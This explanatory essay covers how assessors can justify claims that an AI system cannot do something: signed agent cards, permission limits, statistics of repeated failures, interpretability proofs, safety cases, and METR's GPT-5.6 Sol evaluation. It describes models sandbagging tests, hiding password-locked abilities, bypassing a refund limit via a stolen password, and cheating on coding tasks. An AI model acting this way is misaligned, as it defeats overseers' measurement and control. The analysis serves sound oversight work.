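Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards. AG2's developer guide *Card Signing* explains that cards are signed because a client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. Someone who altered the card could redirect the client to another computer, remove a security requirement or advertise abilities that the agent doesn't have.

To sign a card, the provider puts its contents into a standard order and layout, then uses a secret key to produce a signature for that text. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a word of the card. Both signing and checking are optional.

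A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card, but the client still has to know whose key it is. As the Agentic AI Foundation describes, the client can fetch the public key from an address named in the signature. An impostor could sign a false card and name its own address, so the client needs a list of addresses or keys it already trusts.

Even when checked with the right key, the signature doesn't show that the declaration is true. A provider can sign a card that leaves out a dangerous skill, or change the model the next day and keep the same card. An attestation could link the card to the running configuration, but the list of skills would still be the provider's claim.

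### Limits that don't depend on the model

Permissions can limit what a whole system can do, even when nobody knows what its model can do. Suppose a company's agent can only read customers' invoices, send emails and issue refunds. The payment service rejects any refund above $50 and allows 20 a day. The agent can then refund at most $1,000 a day through that service, however capable its model is and even if the model deliberately underperformed in tests.

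The limit holds because separate software enforces it. If the company had only told the model to keep refunds below $50, the limit would depend on the model following that instruction.

Tools can be more dangerous together than separately. With access to both invoices and email, the agent could send one customer's invoices to another, which it couldn't do with either tool alone. An assessor therefore has to consider sequences of tool calls. Planning software could help, because simple tools, unlike the model, have fixed inputs and effects. The assessor would describe each tool and have the software search for any sequence that leads to a forbidden result. If the descriptions are complete and no such sequence exists, even a perfect model couldn't use the tools to cause that result. The model also can't mislead the assessor, because the assessor is testing the tools.

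This works only if the enforcement has no holes, and a model that is good at hacking may find one that the assessor missed. Permissions also do little about dangerous knowledge. Taking away a model's tools doesn't stop it from explaining how to make a virus, and the explanation itself is harmful.

### When the configuration changes

A bound based on permissions applies only to one configuration. If the company gives the agent a command line so that it can produce better reports, the agent may be able to read the payment service's password from a file and bypass the refund tool. The $1,000 limit then no longer holds, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

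*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI systems with aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification. AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and wider access to tools, which invalidates evidence collected earlier. Many companies also rent models that the supplier can update without notice.

If the model is replaced, test scores for the old one may be weak evidence of what the new one can do. A limit enforced by the payment service still applies, unless the new model is better at finding a way round it. Adding a tool can invalidate both types of evidence.

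Delegation makes the configuration harder to define. An agent that uses A2A can pass tasks to other agents, so it can in effect use their tools too. If one of those agents gains access to a bank account, the first agent may be able to move money even though its own permissions haven't changed. To keep the bound, the company would have to restrict which agents its own agent can contact and what it can ask them to do.

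A customer can enforce such limits on its own network and check them after every change. A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model has less control, because each customer will choose different tools. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model with no restrictions.

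## When does the evidence justify saying that a system cannot do something?

Permissions can limit what a system does even when its model is capable of more, but a regulator who can't control the system's tools has to judge the model itself. The usual evidence that a model can't do something is a series of failed attempts, and a short calculation gives the limit of what those failures can show.

### What 300 failures show

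Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, an assessor rules out any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 failures the limit is about 3/300, or 1%.

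Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. The last column below gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if the true rate equals the limit.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on success rate | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

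To show that the attacker's chance of success is below 5%, the assessor needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker might make. That is practical for short questions but not for long tasks. At 100 million tokens per attempt, even 300 attempts at one of AISI's cyber ranges would take 30 billion tokens.

The limit also has a built-in 5% error rate. Among 100 models that each succeed 1% of the time, about five would fail all 300 attempts. Attempts that share a fault are not independent, so if a broken network connection made every attempt fail, 300 failures are no more evidence about the model than one.

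Any limit inferred from failed tests applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools that the assessor used. Even 30,000 failures would not rule out an ability that the system shows only when the prompt contains a particular password.

### Proofs from the weights

A proof based on a model's weights could cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained 151 of these networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

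There are only about 17 million possible lists of four such numbers, so the researchers could prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. Nobody could run a language model on every possible input, so they also looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how the networks work. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

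One shorter proof relies on a property of this design. Each list has a set of related lists that are simpler because they contain at most three different numbers. If a network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original list. Other proofs replace parts of the network with rough approximations and allow for the error. The researchers tried 102 strategies in all, including these:

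| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of how the network works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part, with a crude allowance for error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally good in every row. The shorter proofs establish less because the researchers have to assume the worst about anything they haven't checked. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two parts, which are 5 and −3 on one input and −3 and 5 on another. The true score is 2 both times. If the researchers save work by checking each part separately, they have to allow for both parts being −3 at once, so they can guarantee only that the score is at least −6.

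A proof that approximates several connected parts of a network must allow for the worst-case error in each part, and these allowances add up. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why small errors inside a network don't add up in practice.

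All these proofs set a lower bound on accuracy, but showing that a model can't do something requires an upper bound. The method could provide one in principle, because the researchers can choose any precisely defined score. If they scored failures, a proof that a model fails at least 99% of the time would also prove that it succeeds at most 1% of the time. But they would then have to count everything they don't understand about the model as a possible success. If they understood the model poorly, they could prove only that it succeeds at most 100% of the time, which is true of any model.

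Somebody would also have to define the task mathematically, which is easy for finding the largest number and very hard for damaging a power station. The proofs are about average performance over a chosen set of inputs, so a locked ability hardly affects the average if only one prompt in a trillion contains its password.

### How far the proofs have scaled

Later work has extended these proofs to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that one layer, which earlier researchers had treated as a black box, approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. This let them put a meaningful limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

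A good explanation of one network may not fit another that does the same task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports proofs for 100 networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For about half, the proofs guaranteed an accuracy near 100%. For the rest, the guaranteed minimum was 0%, because the explanation the proofs relied on didn't hold.

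People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool like a sparse autoencoder but covering many layers at once. The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds within a single layer but none for the whole model, and the paper calls it "not yet practically applicable to large models".

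The guarantees available for larger models are narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents guarantees for transformers of the size that developers train on general text. These guarantees cover properties such as which tokens one part of the model attends to most, and they hold for all small changes to a given input. An assessor couldn't use them to derive a limit on what the model can do.

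The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a stricter test of understanding. Roughly, an explanation has to predict a model's accuracy as well as sampling does for the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models for such tests. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, ARC still can't explain the accuracy of a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

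The problem is easier if we don't demand proof. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the weights transform a whole range of inputs at once. For example, let *a* and *b* be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3*a* + 4*b* has mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, and we can calculate without sampling that it exceeds 15 about 0.13% of the time.

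Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple sums, so the researchers approximate. Their method did best on rare events, which are what an assessor of dangerous abilities worries about. Once an event is rarer than 1 in *N*, an estimate from *N* samples is worse than guessing zero. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples take, their method was off by less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,700.

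These networks, though, were untrained and had random weights. For trained networks, or ones deliberately tampered with, Wu and colleagues expect to need a record of how the weights were produced. An assessor would have to get that record from the developer, who may be hiding something.

### The parts of an inability argument

Nobody can derive a large model's limits from its weights, so assessors have to combine test results with judgement. Other industries do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

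The simplest kind of safety case for AI is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer shows that the system stays below a set of red lines and so couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. They count a system as unable to do something only if it couldn't do it even without safeguards, so a model that could write an exploit but refuses to doesn't qualify.

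Their template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into claims that tests can support. The developer first describes the harm by naming an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer starts with the least demanding attacks that could do harm, on the assumption that a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is open to doubt, because what is hard for a person may be easy for a model.

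The developer then chooses proxy tasks, safe tests that stand in for the harmful act, and compares the results with a human standard. In the example above, the model must not enable the amateur to do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. At each step the developer writes down its assumptions and how the argument could fail. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard of acceptable risk because they think nobody can yet connect test scores to a numerical one.

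In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine three of the assumptions behind a claim that a model cannot cause a particular harm. These are that the developer has considered every route to the harm, that any model able to cause the harm could also do the proxy tasks, so that failing them rules it out, and that the assessors have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three when the danger comes from human attackers, because assessors only have to do as well as those attackers and can have better access to the model. If the danger is a model acting on its own, assessors have to find the limit of what it can do, including by methods no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify a claim to have found that limit.

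One proposal is that developers publish their assumptions for outside experts to review, and that regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions takes little effort and would expose weak arguments, but halting development is a far bigger step. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would already have to stop any developer whose case for safety depends on showing that its model couldn't act dangerously on its own.

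### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model and claims it can't be used to attack water-treatment plants. The regulator first asks for a more exact claim, and the developer states that a customer with ordinary IT skills, no knowledge of industrial equipment and $10,000 to spend can't use the model to change a plant's chemical dosing over the network.

Next, experts look for a task that every such attack requires. There are many ways into a plant's network, but the attacker always has to change the dosing without triggering the safety shutdown. The experts build ten simulated plants to test this step. One expert objects that the model could phone an employee and talk them into changing the dosing. The claim therefore includes the words "over the network", and persuasion needs a separate test.

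The assessors then try to draw out the model's best performance. They use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests and fine-tune it on correct solutions for an eleventh plant, with the same instructions as in the test. The model attempts each of the ten plants 30 times and fails every time.

The 300 failures across all ten plants put an upper limit of 1% on the model's average success rate. The limit for any single plant is 9.5%, because the model made only 30 attempts at each. If the model succeeded 9.5% of the time at one plant and never at the others, its average would still be below 1%, but an attacker who picked that plant would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

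The regulator therefore wants a margin. The assessors give the model more help than the attacker could get, such as the equipment manual and the rules that trigger the shutdown, and it still fails. It succeeds only when they supply everything except the final command. This suggests that the model is well short of the ability. Its success with that much help also shows that the simulator works and that the model can pass the test.

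Finally, the developer lists what the argument assumes. The table shows how far four kinds of evidence support each assumption.

| Assumption | Self-report | Activation readouts | Training on solutions | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts know every route to the harm | May suggest a missing route | None | None | None |
| Every attack requires the tested step | None | None | None | None |
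| The model was not sandbagging | Very weak | Weak | Strong, unless the model resists training | None |
| Attackers can't get more out of the model than the assessors did | None | Weak | Partial | None |
| Customers get the model that the assessors tested | None | None | None | Strong, if customers check |
| Nobody will find a better method later | None | None | None | None |

Self-report adds the least evidence. Asking the model whether it is holding back can produce a useful admission, but a denial hardly counts, just as the probability of sandbagging barely fell when an introspection adapter reported nothing. Activation readouts may show that the model has more information about the equipment than its answers suggest, which would justify further testing. Training provides the strongest evidence that the failures were genuine. Attestation only links the result to the model on sale.

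None of the four shows that the experts have thought of every route, that the tested step is unavoidable, or that nobody will find a better method. To check the first two, the regulator can compare the experts' analysis with past attacks and ask other experts to look for gaps, but it has to forecast whether someone will find a better method.

The evidence would justify saying that, in tests that ended on 1 March, this version of the model never changed the dosing in 300 attempts at ten simulated plants, even after it was trained on solutions and given the manual. Given the expert analysis, the regulator could reasonably add that the model is unlikely to enable a customer of the kind described to carry out such an attack. Saying that the model can't attack water plants would go beyond the evidence.

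### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard even measuring what a model can do can be. Like AISI, METR estimates a time horizon, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. According to Transformer, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The model often cheated, so METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

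The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the five gives 40%, based on half as many tasks. METR tried all three approaches with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
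| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR scored cheating in three ways and did not consider any of the results a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it doesn't give an upper limit on what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success is the cautious choice for an upper limit, but the result is too high for METR's tasks to measure.

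METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It reached this conclusion because other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI abilities together suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

This is a reasonable forecast but a weak argument for inability. The trend is evidence about what new models are usually like, so it would mislead if there were a sudden jump, which is the case that matters most. The margin is also unclear. The model is far from running a months-long research project if its horizon is 11 hours, but much closer if its horizon is 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

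Readers can't check the benchmark scores METR relied on. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions based on nonpublic information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When the conclusion expires

An earlier METR conclusion shows how soon such findings can go out of date. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research. In November, METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still counted as an incremental development. Its estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and OpenAI had made no risky changes to its design, training incentives or means of acting.

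Seven months later, the lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long. This didn't refute what METR had written about the older model, but a regulator still using the November report to judge OpenAI's best model would have been badly out of date.

A conclusion can also stop being valid when the model stays the same. AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when it raised the token budget. If a regulator had earlier decided that a horizon of 8 hours would be dangerous and that a fourfold margin was safe, the larger budget alone would have pushed the estimate past the danger threshold.

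In other industries, safety cases allow for change, and engineers maintain them from the start of development until they take the system out of service, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes. The template by Goemans and colleagues likewise includes monitoring for new kinds of attack after release and a written procedure for revising the case. Lee and colleagues propose going further by linking each claim to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. This would detect increases in the abilities being measured but miss any ability that nobody has yet got the system to show.

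California's SB 53 requires leading developers to report on risks from their internal use of AI every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They recommend that developers also report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a quarterly report could easily have come too late.

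For the water plants, the regulator could let the conclusion lapse after three months, or sooner if the developer changes the weights or adds a tool. It should also lapse if someone publishes a method that greatly improves the performance of similar models on similar tasks. The assessors would then repeat the test with the new method, even if the developer had changed nothing.

The regulator could also watch for early signs. The current model changes the dosing only when it is given everything but the final command. If the next version needs only the manual, most of the safety margin is gone. But Barnett and Thiergart caution that nobody can yet show that such a warning will come before the stronger ability, or early enough to act on. A new model might gain the weaker and the stronger ability at the same time.

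Letting a conclusion lapse is useful only if the regulator can still act on the model. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or restrict who uses it but can't take back published weights, so Goemans and colleagues think a safety case for an open model may need to account for developments further in the future. The claim would have to hold against every elicitation method that anyone develops while copies of the weights exist.
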